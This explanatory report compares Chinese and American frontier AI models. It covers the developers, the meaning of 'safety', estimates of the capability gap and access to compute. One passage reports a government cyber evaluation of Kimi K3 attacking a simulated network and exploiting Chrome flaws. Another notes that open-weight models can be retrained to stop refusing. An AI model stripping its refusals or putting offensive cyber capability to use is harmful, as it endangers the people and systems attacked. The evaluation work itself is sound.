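# Is China still in the AI race, and how does its safety work compare with the West's?

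## Who is competing, and what do "race", "frontier" and "safety" mean here?

Nearly all the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models are in the United States or China. American companies have led since chatbots became a consumer product in late 2022. Chinese companies have followed closely enough that politicians, investors and researchers now argue over whether the United States can risk slowing down for the sake of safety. People on all sides use the main terms loosely. "Race" can refer to at least three different contests, the models at the "frontier" change every few weeks, and the Chinese word for "safety" also means "security".

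### The companies

OpenAI makes the GPT models and ChatGPT. Anthropic makes Claude, which programmers use heavily, and Google makes Gemini. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, calls the frontier largely a contest among these three. Meta and Elon Musk's xAI (now also called SpaceXAI) are behind them. Meta has long been known for its freely downloadable Llama models, and xAI makes Grok. Nvidia releases models too, but it matters far more as the designer of the chips that most of the others depend on.

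The Chinese field is more crowded. Seven developers come up again and again:

- DeepSeek, in Hangzhou, began in 2023 as an offshoot of High-Flyer, a hedge fund that trades by algorithm. According to CNA's *The faces behind China's AI rise*, its founder Liang Wenfeng had put the fund's profits into more than 10,000 Nvidia chips before US restrictions took hold. DeepSeek is known for strong models at low prices.
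- Alibaba, the e-commerce group, makes the Qwen models, which programmers around the world download and adapt.
- Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up under Yang Zhilin, makes the Kimi models.
- Z.ai, formerly Zhipu AI, came out of Tsinghua University in 2019. Its GLM models have a following among programmers, and it sells chatbot tools to Chinese businesses. Its co-founder Tang Jie once taught Yang Zhilin.
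- ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, runs Doubao, the most popular chatbot in China, with more than 300 million monthly users by the count in Swissinfo's *Os principais atores da IA na China*, an AFP guide to the industry. It also makes the video generator Seedance.
- Tencent owns WeChat, the messaging app that over a billion people use, and has a name for caution in AI. It is testing an AI agent (a program that carries out tasks for its user) inside WeChat.
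- MiniMax, another start-up, offers products that run from virtual assistants to video generation.

Baidu, Huawei, the phone maker Xiaomi and the food-delivery company Meituan also have their own model families. Gul counts this spread as a strength, because one or two companies can fail without taking China out of the race. But it also makes a safety agreement harder, because a promise that three American companies could keep between them would have to bind many more in China.

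### How a model is made and run

A large language model is a very long list of numbers, called parameters or weights, that a program uses to predict the next piece of a text. Training sets these numbers, starting with a stage called pretraining, in which the program goes through trillions of fragments of text, called tokens, and predicts each one from those before it. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm adjusts the parameters slightly in the direction that would have made those predictions more accurate. The result is a base model, which can continue almost any text but is a poor assistant.

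Post-training makes the base model useful. Engineers first train it on examples of good answers, then give it tasks whose results can be checked automatically, such as repairing a faulty program. In this second step, called reinforcement learning, training strengthens whatever led to success. Post-training alone can improve a model a great deal. Z.ai built GLM-5.3, announced in August 2026, on the same base model as GLM-5.2 and only extended the post-training. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* calls the size of the resulting rise in scores "somewhat astounding".

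Running a trained model, called inference, repeats the guessing step once for each token of the answer and does not change the parameters.

Both training and running a model take compute, meaning processing power, mostly from specialised chips. A common rule of thumb is that pretraining takes about 6 × N × D arithmetic operations and running takes about 2 × N for each token processed, where N is the number of parameters the model uses for each token and D is the number of tokens in the training text. For example, a hypothetical model that uses 100 billion parameters per token and trains on 20 trillion tokens would need 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations for pretraining. This would take about 35 days on 10,000 chips that each sustain 400 trillion operations a second. A developer with a tenth of the chips would need nearly a year, or would have to train a smaller model. Many developers lower N with a "mixture-of-experts"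 design, which activates only some of the parameters for any one token. In testimony to a committee of the US House of Representatives, *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, Chan (2026) reports that Chinese developers rely heavily on this design because they have less compute.

Developers also differ in what they do with the finished weights. The developer of a closed model keeps them on its own servers or those of licensed hosts, and users send in requests through an app or a programming interface. The developer can watch those requests, refuse some of them, and change or withdraw the model. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights as a file. Anyone with enough hardware can then run the model privately and train it further, including training it to stop refusing dangerous requests, and nobody can recall the copies. ("Open-weight" promises less than "open-source",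 a term that many writers use for the same models: the training data and much of the code usually stay private.)

Most of the top American models are closed and many of the top Chinese ones are open, but there are exceptions on both sides. Chan lists open models from Google, OpenAI and Nvidia. Z.ai initially held back the weights of GLM-5.3 because the model had become good at finding and analysing software vulnerabilities. It planned to have selected security partners test the model before wider access, and to release the weights once the safety evaluations were complete. Interconnects credits Z.ai for this and for monitoring requests on its own service, but doubts that such monitoring helps much once the weights are out. That doubt seems right for any safeguard that runs on the developer's servers.

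### From the 2017 plan to Kimi K3

Since 2017, when its government issued the New Generation AI Development Plan, China has aimed to lead the world in AI by 2030. Singer and Sheehan (2025), in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, write that China's top leaders began paying close attention to AI that same year. They describe policy since then as alternating between growth and control, depending on how strong China believes its technology and economy to be.

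In October 2022, the Biden administration restricted exports to China of advanced AI chips and the tools for making them. It tightened the rules a year later. ChatGPT appeared within weeks of the first restrictions, so Chinese companies entered the chatbot business just as the best chips became hard to get. Z.ai released its first chat model in March 2023.

DeepSeek's release of R1 in January 2025 changed opinion abroad. R1 was a reasoning model, which writes out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers, and DeepSeek claimed that it matched American rivals at a fraction of the cost. Investors had priced American technology companies on the belief that leading AI required enormous spending on chips. Gul puts the fall in US technology shares at $1 trillion. The fall reflected investors' assumptions more than R1's quality, but after it few people in Washington treated Chinese AI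 as a distant second.

Stronger models followed in 2026: DeepSeek's V4 in April, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 in June, and in July Moonshot's Kimi K3, an open-weight model with about three times the parameters of GLM-5.3. Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models by their combined benchmark results, placed K3 third in the world, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. By September K3 had fallen to ninth because American companies had released newer models, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US*.

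A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability that any model has reached at the time, so a model like K3 can lose the label without changing. The label also depends on which models companies choose to release. Interconnects estimates that Z.ai publishes a model within days of finishing it, while OpenAI and Anthropic tend to take months, and considers it very likely that both American companies have much better models in house than Z.ai or Moonshot. If so, public rankings compare China's newest models with American models finished months earlier, which makes the two countries look closer than they are.

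### Three races

"The AI race" often means the race to build the most capable model. Many people who use the phrase see the finish line as artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that matches people at most intellectual work. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) collects statements from those who want America to win. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic have both argued that a more democratic world depends on democracies reaching AGI before authoritarian states. In 2024, a commission that advises the US Congress proposed a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project, and the White House put "Winning the Race" in the title of its AI Action Plan.

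Critics dispute that China is racing the US. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes the view that the story of a US-China race for dominance began as a fiction, promoted almost only in the West, and that the companies racing to AGI are mostly American and mostly racing each other. Whether China has joined that race depends on its aims, and the evidence on those is mixed enough to need separate treatment. Whatever the Chinese government wants from AGI, Chinese developers release models that compete with American ones for users, so there is still a contest in capability in this weaker sense.

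A second race is to use AI most widely, in factories, hospitals, offices and machines. Chinese policy documents focus on this race. According to RAND's *Full Stack* (2025), the government wants AI to be a $100 billion industry by 2030, creating more than $1 trillion of additional value in other industries. It is hard to establish who is ahead. CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race* warns that surveys of AI adoption in the two countries contradict each other, depending on who was surveyed and what counted as use.

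The third race is for military advantage. *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model*, an article in The Cipher Brief, argues that once models are good enough, the advantage passes to whoever deploys them faster, has better operational data and connects them to command systems. On that view, a three-month lead in model quality can disappear quickly. The US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, signed a strategy in January 2026 that rests on similar reasoning and treats moving too slowly as a greater danger than moving imperfectly.

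A country can lead in one of these races and trail in another, so an American lead on benchmarks is weak evidence about whose factories or armed forces gain more from AI. The rest of this report is mostly about the first race, to build better models, because the case against slowing down depends on it. If the leader stops training better models, the follower has time to catch up. The report discusses wide use and military power where they affect how much such a lead matters.

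### One word for safety and security

Chinese technical writing normally uses one word, *anquan* (安全), for both "safety" and "security". *Not All Anquan Is the Same* (Zhao, 2026), a proposal addressed to Chinese engineers, starts from the British government's decision in February 2025 to rename its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The change signalled a turn towards national security and criminal misuse, but a literal Chinese translation of the name would stay the same.

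Zhao, of Wuhan University, borrows a distinction in which safety concerns the harm a system may do to its surroundings, and security concerns the harm that something in the surroundings may do to the system. A self-driving car that misjudges a pedestrian because its sensors are poor has a safety problem. A car whose software an attacker can alter remotely has a security problem, which may then cause an accident. If a review document calls both *anquan* problems, Zhao argues, the reviewers may check the car for dangerous failures and never ask for an analysis of possible attackers. Zhao would like engineers to keep *anquan* for safety and use *anbao* for security, but does not propose renaming the laws and national standards that already have *anquan* in their titles.

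Chinese officials also use the word "safety" for control of political content. Alex Colville's *How China Sees AI Safety* (China Media Project, 2025) examines standards that the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's main AI regulator, released in March 2025. They list 31 safety and security risks, with violations of "core socialist values" at the top, and require developers to test their models on a bank of at least 2,000 questions. A sample question set that one of the bodies behind the standards helped write treats advocacy of human rights as a possible threat to state power. Colville warns Western readers not to assume that "safety" in a Chinese pledge means what they mean by it.

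Others think the official Chinese meaning of "AI safety" is widening. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) describes the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, which two bodies under the CAC published in September 2025. The framework covers nearly thirty risks, including forbidden content but also criminals' misuse of open-weight models, job losses, help with nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and the loss of human control over AI. In an earlier interview with the China Media Project, Sheehan said that officials had once used "AI safety" to refer mostly to ideology and content, but that their usage had recently begun to move closer to the Western sense.

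The two readings conflict less than they seem to, because they rest on different kinds of document. The framework is non-binding guidance, while Sheehan and Singer themselves name control of political content as the main force behind China's binding AI rules so far. The meaning of "AI safety" in a Chinese text depends on what the text regulates, which may be forbidden speech, hacking, the reliability of a machine, an AI that escapes control, or sometimes several of these at once.

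In comparisons with the West, the meaning of "safety" depends on what is being compared. For law, it has to cover everything *anquan* covers, with content control counted separately, because a narrower sense would leave out much of what Chinese regulators enforce. For research on severe risks, company promises and possible agreements between the two governments, it means preventing grave harm through help with weapons or large cyberattacks, or through loss of control. In independent tests of models, it mostly means whether a model refuses dangerous requests and withstands attempts to trick it. Whether a model will discuss Taiwan does not determine whether it passes such a test.

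## How far behind the best American models are Chinese models?

Most 2026 estimates put the best Chinese models four to eight months behind the best American ones, though a few observers have said weeks and others expect nine months. Estimates often differ because people looked at different models or tests. But even for a single model, the estimate can range from about six weeks to eleven months, depending on how one converts a difference in test scores into time.

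### One score from many tests

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, and a model's score is usually the share it solves. No single benchmark can show how AI has developed since 2023, because the tests that were hard then are easy for new models, and 2023 models would score close to zero on the tests that still challenge new models. Developers also report results on different benchmarks, so two models may have few benchmarks in common.

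Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, gets round this with item response theory, a method from the study of exams. It underlies the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which gives each model one score. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, uses a simpler version of the same method. The theory treats each model as a student with an unknown ability and each task as an exam question with an unknown difficulty. In CAISI's version, the chance that a model solves a task is

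p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

where θ is the model's ability and δ the task's difficulty. If the two are equal, the chance is 50%. It rises towards 100% as ability pulls ahead of difficulty, and falls towards zero in the opposite case.

Neither a model's ability nor a task's difficulty is known at the start, so a program estimates them together. A task counts as hard if only able models solve it, and a model counts as able if it solves hard tasks. The program gives every model and task a provisional number, calculates the results those numbers would produce, and adjusts the numbers until the calculated results match the real ones as closely as possible. Some models took several tests, which links the tests and lets an analyst compare two models that never took the same one.

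Epoch and CAISI both score models in arbitrary units. Epoch sets its scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. The best score in the world has risen by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. On CAISI's scale, which resembles chess ratings, a 400-point lead multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. In spring 2026, CAISI scored OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro at 800. That 460-point gap multiplies the odds by about 14, so on a task that DeepSeek's model solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time.

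The ECI works with whole benchmarks instead of single tasks and estimates a second number for each, its slope, which is how sharply scores climb as ability rises. The steeper the slope, the better the benchmark separates models of similar ability. Both versions assume that one number can describe a model's ability at everything. That assumption is shaky for Chinese models because they are close to the frontier in some subjects and far from it in others.

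### From scores to months

The backward-looking gap is how long ago the leader had the capability the follower has now. It can be measured because both models already exist. The forward-looking gap is how long the follower will need to reach the leader's current capability, which has to be forecast. In news reports, "the gap" nearly always means the backward-looking one, though a government wondering how long it could pause before the follower caught up would care more about the forward-looking one.

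The backward-looking and forward-looking gaps are equal only if both sides improve at the same speed. Suppose the follower is *D* points behind, the leader gains *a* points per year and the follower gains *b*. The backward-looking gap is *D*/*a* years and the forward-looking gap is *D*/*b*. If *D* = 7 and *a* = 14, the backward-looking gap is six months. The follower will need more than eight months to reach the leader's current level if it gains 10 points per year, and about four if it gains 20.

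Model scores rise in jumps, so a new Chinese model rarely has exactly the same score as an older American one. The pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) lists three ways to estimate the gap in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* Two of them count from a single American model, either the one scoring just above the Chinese model, which slightly understates the gap, or the one just below, which slightly overstates it. The third fits a line through each country's best models and measures the distance between the lines. This smooths out accidents of timing, but it also hides a real change of pace until several more models confirm it.

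When individual models are matched, the size of the gap depends heavily on the date of the comparison. On 15 July 2026 the best Chinese model on the ECI was Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max, which had just passed Gemini 3 Pro, a Google model almost eight months old. The next day Moonshot released Kimi K3, which scored above GPT-5.3 Codex, a model a little over five months old. The gap had shrunk by two and a half months overnight. It then grew with each day that no Chinese model in Epoch's data beat K3, and was close to seven months by 1 September. Journalists write about the gap mostly when a new Chinese model comes out, which is when the gap is smallest.

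### The main estimates

The longest series comes from Epoch AI, which calculated the gap for every day from 2023 to the end of 2025. For each day, it measured the time since the leading American model had last scored no higher than that day's best Chinese model, treating scores within one point as equal. The gap averaged seven months and was never shorter than four. It peaked at 14 months in May 2024, when a Chinese model first reached the level of the original GPT-4. Every model at the frontier in those three years was American.

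For January to May 2026, Epoch AI compared open-weight models with closed ones. This is nearly the same comparison, because most of the leading Chinese models are open and the American frontier models are closed. The open models were four months behind on average, but Epoch used a more lenient rule. It recalculated the index many times on random resamples of the benchmark results, and counted an open model as having caught up with an older closed one if it scored higher in at least 5% of those runs. Under this rule, the less certain the scores are, the easier it is for a trailing model to count as caught up. When Epoch required the open model's score to be higher outright, the average lag was six months. The average gap in scores was 8 points, or about seven months at 14 points a year.

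In its best-known estimate, CAISI (2026) concluded that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the American frontier. It tested the model on nine benchmarks in five fields (cybersecurity, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics). DeepSeek's own figures showed V4 Pro matching Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old, but in CAISI's tests it performed like GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

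Two of the nine benchmarks were not public. One was a set of abstract puzzles from the ARC Prize Foundation, and the other was PortBench, CAISI's own test of rewriting a program in a different programming language. V4 Pro scored far below GPT-5.5 on both, with 46% against 79% on the puzzles and 44% against 78% on PortBench. CAISI had not released PortBench or a full description of it, so outsiders could not check that part of the result. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* adds that CAISI probably has a political agenda. It says CAISI's chart shows a widening gap, but points out that the gap had stayed roughly constant on the Artificial Analysis index.

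CAISI fixed its list of benchmarks before it saw the results, ran the model with DeepSeek's recommended settings, and checked its set-up by reproducing one of DeepSeek's published scores. Epoch AI's index, which does not depend on CAISI's private tests, gives V4 Pro 149.2 points, just below GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight and a half months earlier. CAISI's estimate of V4 Pro's lag therefore looks sound. It somewhat overstates China's lag, however, because Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released four days before V4 Pro, scored almost two points more on Epoch's index.

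The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), CAISI's counterpart, found a smaller gap. According to NDTV, it found that V4 Pro and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 perform like closed frontier models released four to seven months before them, compared with a gap of six to ten months for most of 2025.

Some widely quoted estimates of the gap are percentages. Stanford University's AI Index put the best American model 2.7% ahead in March 2026. In October, Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 3%, down from 9% in May and 15% earlier in the year, according to Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%*. Bloomberg's figure is based on the LiveBench benchmark, where DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 and the top Anthropic model scored 83.4. Five models ranked above DeepSeek's, and only three of the 15 on the list were Chinese.

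Within weeks, another index gave a very different result. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that in late November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 led the Artificial Analysis index with 65 points, while the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 47. Kimi's score was 28% lower, and models from OpenAI, Google and Meta ranked between the two. Artificial Analysis had recently changed its method and added benchmarks on which Chinese models do slightly worse. Scores from before and after the change are not comparable. For example, the older Kimi K3 had 57 points in July, ten more than its successor had in November.

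Epoch most recently estimated that GLM-5.3 is six to seven months behind Claude Opus 5.5. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* uses the same figure for China as a whole. Tom's Hardware also reports Epoch's estimate, along with a projection that the gap may reach nine months if Chinese developers lose access to American chips and can no longer train on the outputs of American models.

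### Kimi K3 as a worked example

When Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, many people declared the gap closed. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) suggested that the eight-month lead CAISI had measured in April might have collapsed. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, titled his report "China has caught up in frontier AI", according to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. Interconnects more cautiously estimated that a gap of six to nine months had shrunk to perhaps three to five. Moonshot AI's own announcement, *Kimi K3*, said the model still trailed Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall.

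scaling01 worked out the gap in several ways within days of the release. On the Artificial Analysis index, K3 fell between Claude Opus 4.8, then 49 days old, and Claude Fable 5, then 37 days old. That puts it 1.2 to 1.6 months behind, or about 1.5 if one interpolates between the two. Trend lines through each country's best models gave 2.9 months. Even the short figure depends on which neighbour one picks. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026) describes the model's score as comparable to those of Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, and GPT-5.5 was already 2.8 months old.

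Epoch had not yet scored K3, so scaling01 estimated its ECI from the available benchmark results and got 155.5. This put K3 between GPT-5.3 Codex (5 February) and GPT-5.4 Pro (5 March), so the gap was 4.4 to 5.3 months. The estimate was very close to GPT-5.3 Codex's score, so interpolating between the two models gave 5.3 months. The trend lines gave 6.1 months.

Epoch has since published its own score for K3, 157.3, almost two points higher than scaling01's estimate. K3 is still between the same two American models, now about halfway, which makes the gap 4.9 months. Using Epoch's trend line for the frontier instead gives 5.1 months. But Epoch's 90% confidence interval for K3 runs from 154.7 to 159.7, and the frontier took more than four months to rise that much. K3 could therefore have been about three to seven months behind.

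To estimate the forward-looking gap, scaling01 projected when a Chinese model would match the estimated ECI of 161 for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic launched on 7 April. The Chinese trend line reaches that level in March 2027, 11 months after the launch. Moonshot and Z.ai have improved faster than the Chinese average, and their separate trend lines reach it in late December 2026, 8.6 and 8.8 months after the launch. From K3's release in July, these dates were only five to eight months away, and Epoch's higher score for K3 would bring them closer still.

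| How the gap was measured | Months |
|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index, nearest American models | 1.2–1.6 |
| Artificial Analysis index, trend lines | 2.9 |
| Estimated ECI, nearest American models | 4.4–5.3 |
| Estimated ECI, trend lines | 6.1 |
| Epoch's own ECI score, against Epoch's trend line | 5.1 |
| Estimated ECI, looking forward to Mythos Preview | 8.6–11 |

The estimate rises from one and a half months to five because the two indexes contain different benchmarks. By scaling01's count, agent tasks and short coding problems made up 58% of the Artificial Analysis index, and K3 is very good at both. It beat every American model on one public ranking of web-page design. It did poorly on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, scoring below the seven-month-old GPT-5.2 Pro. Artificial Analysis sets each benchmark's weight by hand. The ECI relies less on such choices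 because its statistical fit accounts for how hard each benchmark is and how well it separates models.

scaling01 prefers the ECI and regards the other index as a measure of everyday usefulness. For judging general capability that seems right, but everyday usefulness and progress in AI research overlap. K3 also matched Claude Fable 5 at writing the low-level code that makes AI chips run efficiently, and researchers who can do that faster can run more experiments.

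If current trends continue, Chinese models will overtake American ones on the Artificial Analysis index in late 2027, but never on the ECI.

K3 was furthest behind in cyberattacks. In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), K3 attacked a simulated company network, a 32-step task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. It reached step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, and the two strongest American models did so in six and seven. In a second test, the models tried to exploit 41 known flaws in the part of Chrome that runs web code. K3 never produced a full exploit, which lets the attacker run any program on the target, while the best American models produced 20 on average. UK AISI and CAISI call these results preliminary, and they base their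 overall cyber score for K3 on the second test alone.

### What distorts the figures

Developers choose which results to publish. Moonshot reported results for K3 on 35 benchmarks. K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12. By scaling01's count, 24 of the 35 tested vision or agent tasks. None tested long documents or cyber skills, and scaling01 considers none a serious mathematics test. DeepSeek's choice of benchmarks for V4 Pro made the gap look like two months rather than eight.

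A related problem is that developers can tune their models to public benchmarks. Epoch AI warns that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than closed ones, plausibly for this reason, so its index may understate the gap. In *On Kimi K3*, thezvi also thinks that K3's benchmark results overstate its ability. But private tests do not always widen the gap. On a benchmark of office work whose tasks Artificial Analysis keeps entirely private, K3 scored 1,543 points, behind only Claude Fable 5 with 1,574. However, K3 was slow, taking almost an hour per task, and it cost more to run than Opus 4.8.

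Percentages mislead most when both models solve nearly everything, because a small difference in scores can then hide a large difference in reliability. A model that scores 97% fails three times as often as one that scores 99%. The size of the gap also depends on the test. In CAISI's evaluation, V4 Pro scored 3% lower than GPT-5.5 on one mathematics competition (97% against 100%) and 55% lower on hacking challenges (32% against 71%). The percentages from Stanford and Bloomberg Intelligence therefore do not contradict a gap of several months, and converting them into months requires knowing how fast scores on the test have been rising.

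All these estimates use release dates, and American developers tend to hold finished models back for longer than Chinese ones do. Anthropic was using Mythos Preview internally by 24 February, six weeks before its launch, although that may have been an earlier version. Counting from February adds about 1.4 months to the forward-looking gap. The backward-looking gap for K3 stays the same, because K3 was well below Mythos Preview. But if the older American models that K3 did match were also held back for longer than K3 was, the true gap is five months plus the difference. scaling01 guesses that more thorough safety testing in the United States might account for about a month.

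Tests can make Chinese models look weaker than they are, because results depend on elicitation, which means finding the instructions, tools and computing budget that bring out a model's best performance. An American developer knows how to do this for its own model, while a government institute that downloads a Chinese one usually has a standard set-up and limited time. CAISI notes that its scores on a well-known software benchmark tend to be lower than other testers', probably because of its instructions, tools and budgets. Since it used the same budgets and tools for every model, this would distort the gap only if it lowered the Chinese models' scores more. For K3, the way Moonshot hosted the model limited which cyber tests the two institutes could run. Once a model's weights are public, anyone can keep looking for better ways to use it, so early results for an open model may underestimate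 what people will eventually be able to do with it.

Capability scores also don't measure cost. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that K3 cost $0.94 per task on its index, close to GPT-5.6 Sol at $1.04. DeepSeek V4 Pro, a weaker model, cost $0.04. For a business with simple tasks, that lower price may matter more than half a year of progress in capability.

### Size and direction

Most of the distortions make the gap look smaller than it is. The most defensible estimate for the second half of 2026 seems to be that the best Chinese model is five to seven months behind on general capability. Just after a strong Chinese release, the gap is at the low end of that range or below it. The gap appears to be larger for cyberattacks, and is close to zero for web design and some kinds of coding. An American model ranks first on all of the general indexes. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*,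 Qian also observes that American models came first in evaluations over the past year, and argues that people keep describing China as catching up regardless.

It is harder to tell whether the gap is closing, but Epoch AI's data allow a rough answer. The table covers six Chinese models, each of which had the highest ECI of any Chinese model when it was released. It shows how much earlier the frontier trend line had passed each model's score.

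| Chinese model | Release | ECI | Months behind the trend line |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 139.7 | 2.2 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | July 2025 | 144.8 | 4.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 146.5 | 6.9 |
| Kimi K2.6 | April 2026 | 151.0 | 7.6 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | May 2026 | 153.6 | 6.4 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 157.3 | 5.1 |

By this measure, the gap was smallest in January 2025, widened for more than a year, and then narrowed partway back in three months. Each figure could be wrong by two months or more, so small differences mean little, but the widening from R1 to Kimi K2.6 is too large to be noise. CAISI observed part of it in December 2025, when it called Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model so far but found it only modestly better than an earlier DeepSeek model and still behind GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 in software engineering and hacking tasks. UK AISI's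 estimates also show the gap narrowing in 2026, though from a wider starting point.

This uncertainty also affects forecasts. On a straight line from R1 to K3, Chinese models gain about 12 points a year while the American frontier gains 14, so China would never catch up. If the line starts at DeepSeek-V3.2 instead, Chinese models gain about 17 points a year and would catch up in 2028. But the second line is based on only seven months of data, and GLM-5.3's estimated lag of six to seven months gives no sign that the gap kept shrinking after K3.

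## What keeps Chinese developers close, and what holds them back?

Chinese developers trail their American rivals by about half a year, although they have a small fraction of the computing power. That difference alone would put them about a year behind. They make up some of the gap through skilled engineering and some by training on the outputs of American models. In the autumn of 2026, American developers made their models' outputs much harder to train on, and the US government restricted the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

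### Does America have 16 times as much compute?

According to ChinaTalk, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, claimed that the top American AI developers have roughly 16 times the computing power of the Chinese ones, including what the Chinese developers rent abroad. 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that writes about careers and AI risk, applies the figure more broadly, to the United States and China as a whole.

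For whole countries, the ratio depends on which chips one counts. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that at the end of 2025 Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute and five American cloud giants owned over 70%, a ratio of about 14. That count leaves out smuggled and rented chips, which are a large part of what China uses. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* counted chips from every source and estimated China's total at about 2.7 million H100-equivalents, a common unit based on Nvidia's 2022 chip. A colleague instead estimated how much compute Chinese models and their users need and got 2.8 million, though ChinaTalk acknowledges that errors in the two methods may have cancelled out. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the world total at about 20 million H100-equivalents in May 2026. On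 these figures, the five American companies own roughly five times as much compute as all of China can use.

So 16 is a reasonable figure for comparing the leading developers but too high for comparing the two countries, unless one ignores everything China smuggles or rents. The developers' figure matters more for the race to build better models. Understanding AI's *A big lesson of my China visit* cites an estimate that OpenAI alone has about as much compute as the entire Chinese AI industry.

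A very large advantage in compute can produce a modest lead in capabilities. Based on how capabilities have risen with compute in the past, IFP estimated that a 16-fold compute advantage should produce a lead of about 13 months. Sixteen is four doublings, so each doubling adds a little over three months. If that relationship holds, a developer that loses half its chips falls only about three months further behind.

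### Where the chips come from

Chinese developers have not been able to rely on buying American chips legally. Nvidia used to sell them the H20, a chip it had weakened to stay within American limits, but those sales stopped when Washington tightened the limits. In January 2026 the US Commerce Department began reviewing licences to sell the much stronger H200 case by case, instead of presuming it would refuse them, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). The exporter has to certify that US supply is sufficient, an independent American laboratory has to test the chips, and the buyer has to screen remote users. King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, mentions a reported cap of 75,000 chips per customer.

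The Chinese government told its AI companies to hold off on buying Nvidia's H200 chip, to protect the domestic chip industry. According to 80,000 Hours, Chinese companies instead bought more than a million Nvidia graphics cards in 2026. These cards are normally used for gaming and design, and they fall just under the export limits.

Smugglers have supplied China with a large number of AI chips. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that chips with the computing power of between 290,000 and 1.6 million Nvidia H100s reached China illegally through 2025. The median estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of the country's compute. Epoch also found likely evidence of smuggling in customs data. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. One smuggling network replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented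 brand. After Washington threatened to restrict chip shipments to Malaysia, Malaysia began to require export permits, and Chinese server imports from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80%. Enforcement can evidently work, though some of the trade may have moved to other countries.

Chinese AI companies may also have obtained chips through foreign subsidiaries. Quartz (2026) describes the suspicion that companies with operations in places such as Malaysia bought chips there without the required licences, including Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which followed the H100 and H200. On 31 May, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) responded with guidance telling exporters that they need a licence for any company with Chinese headquarters or a Chinese ultimate parent, wherever the chips go (BIS, 2026).

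Renting chips was simpler and, until November 2026, largely unrestricted. American rules stopped Nvidia from selling its best chips to Chinese companies, but they could still use the chips in someone else's data centre. Tencent has a deal to rent from the American company Oracle, and ByteDance runs a cluster in Norway. Most of the rented capacity is in Malaysia and Singapore. In 2025, four Chinese engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia with suitcases that each held 15 hard drives of training data, because sending the data over the internet could have taken months. They planned to train a model on about 300 rented servers and fly home with it. According to Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*, IFP expected remote access to reach a quarter of China's AI compute by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027.

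### Huawei's chips and their limits

Most of China's domestically made AI compute comes from Huawei's Ascend chips. Excluding smuggled and rented chips, Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as the leading source of AI compute in China, at least by rated speed. But Huawei cannot make enough of these chips, and they are weaker than Nvidia's.

The first obstacle is manufacturing. SMIC, which makes Huawei's chips, is stuck at a 7-nanometre process because export controls deny it the machines for anything finer. A finer process fits more circuits on a chip and uses less power per operation. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* makes very generous assumptions about Huawei's output, with production rising from 800,000 AI chips in 2025 to four million in 2027. Huawei's total computing power would still fall relative to Nvidia's, from 5% to 2%, because Nvidia's chips are improving faster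 and it makes more of them. Feith testified in June 2026 that Huawei's newest chip, the Ascend 950PR, still trails Nvidia's H100 from 2022.

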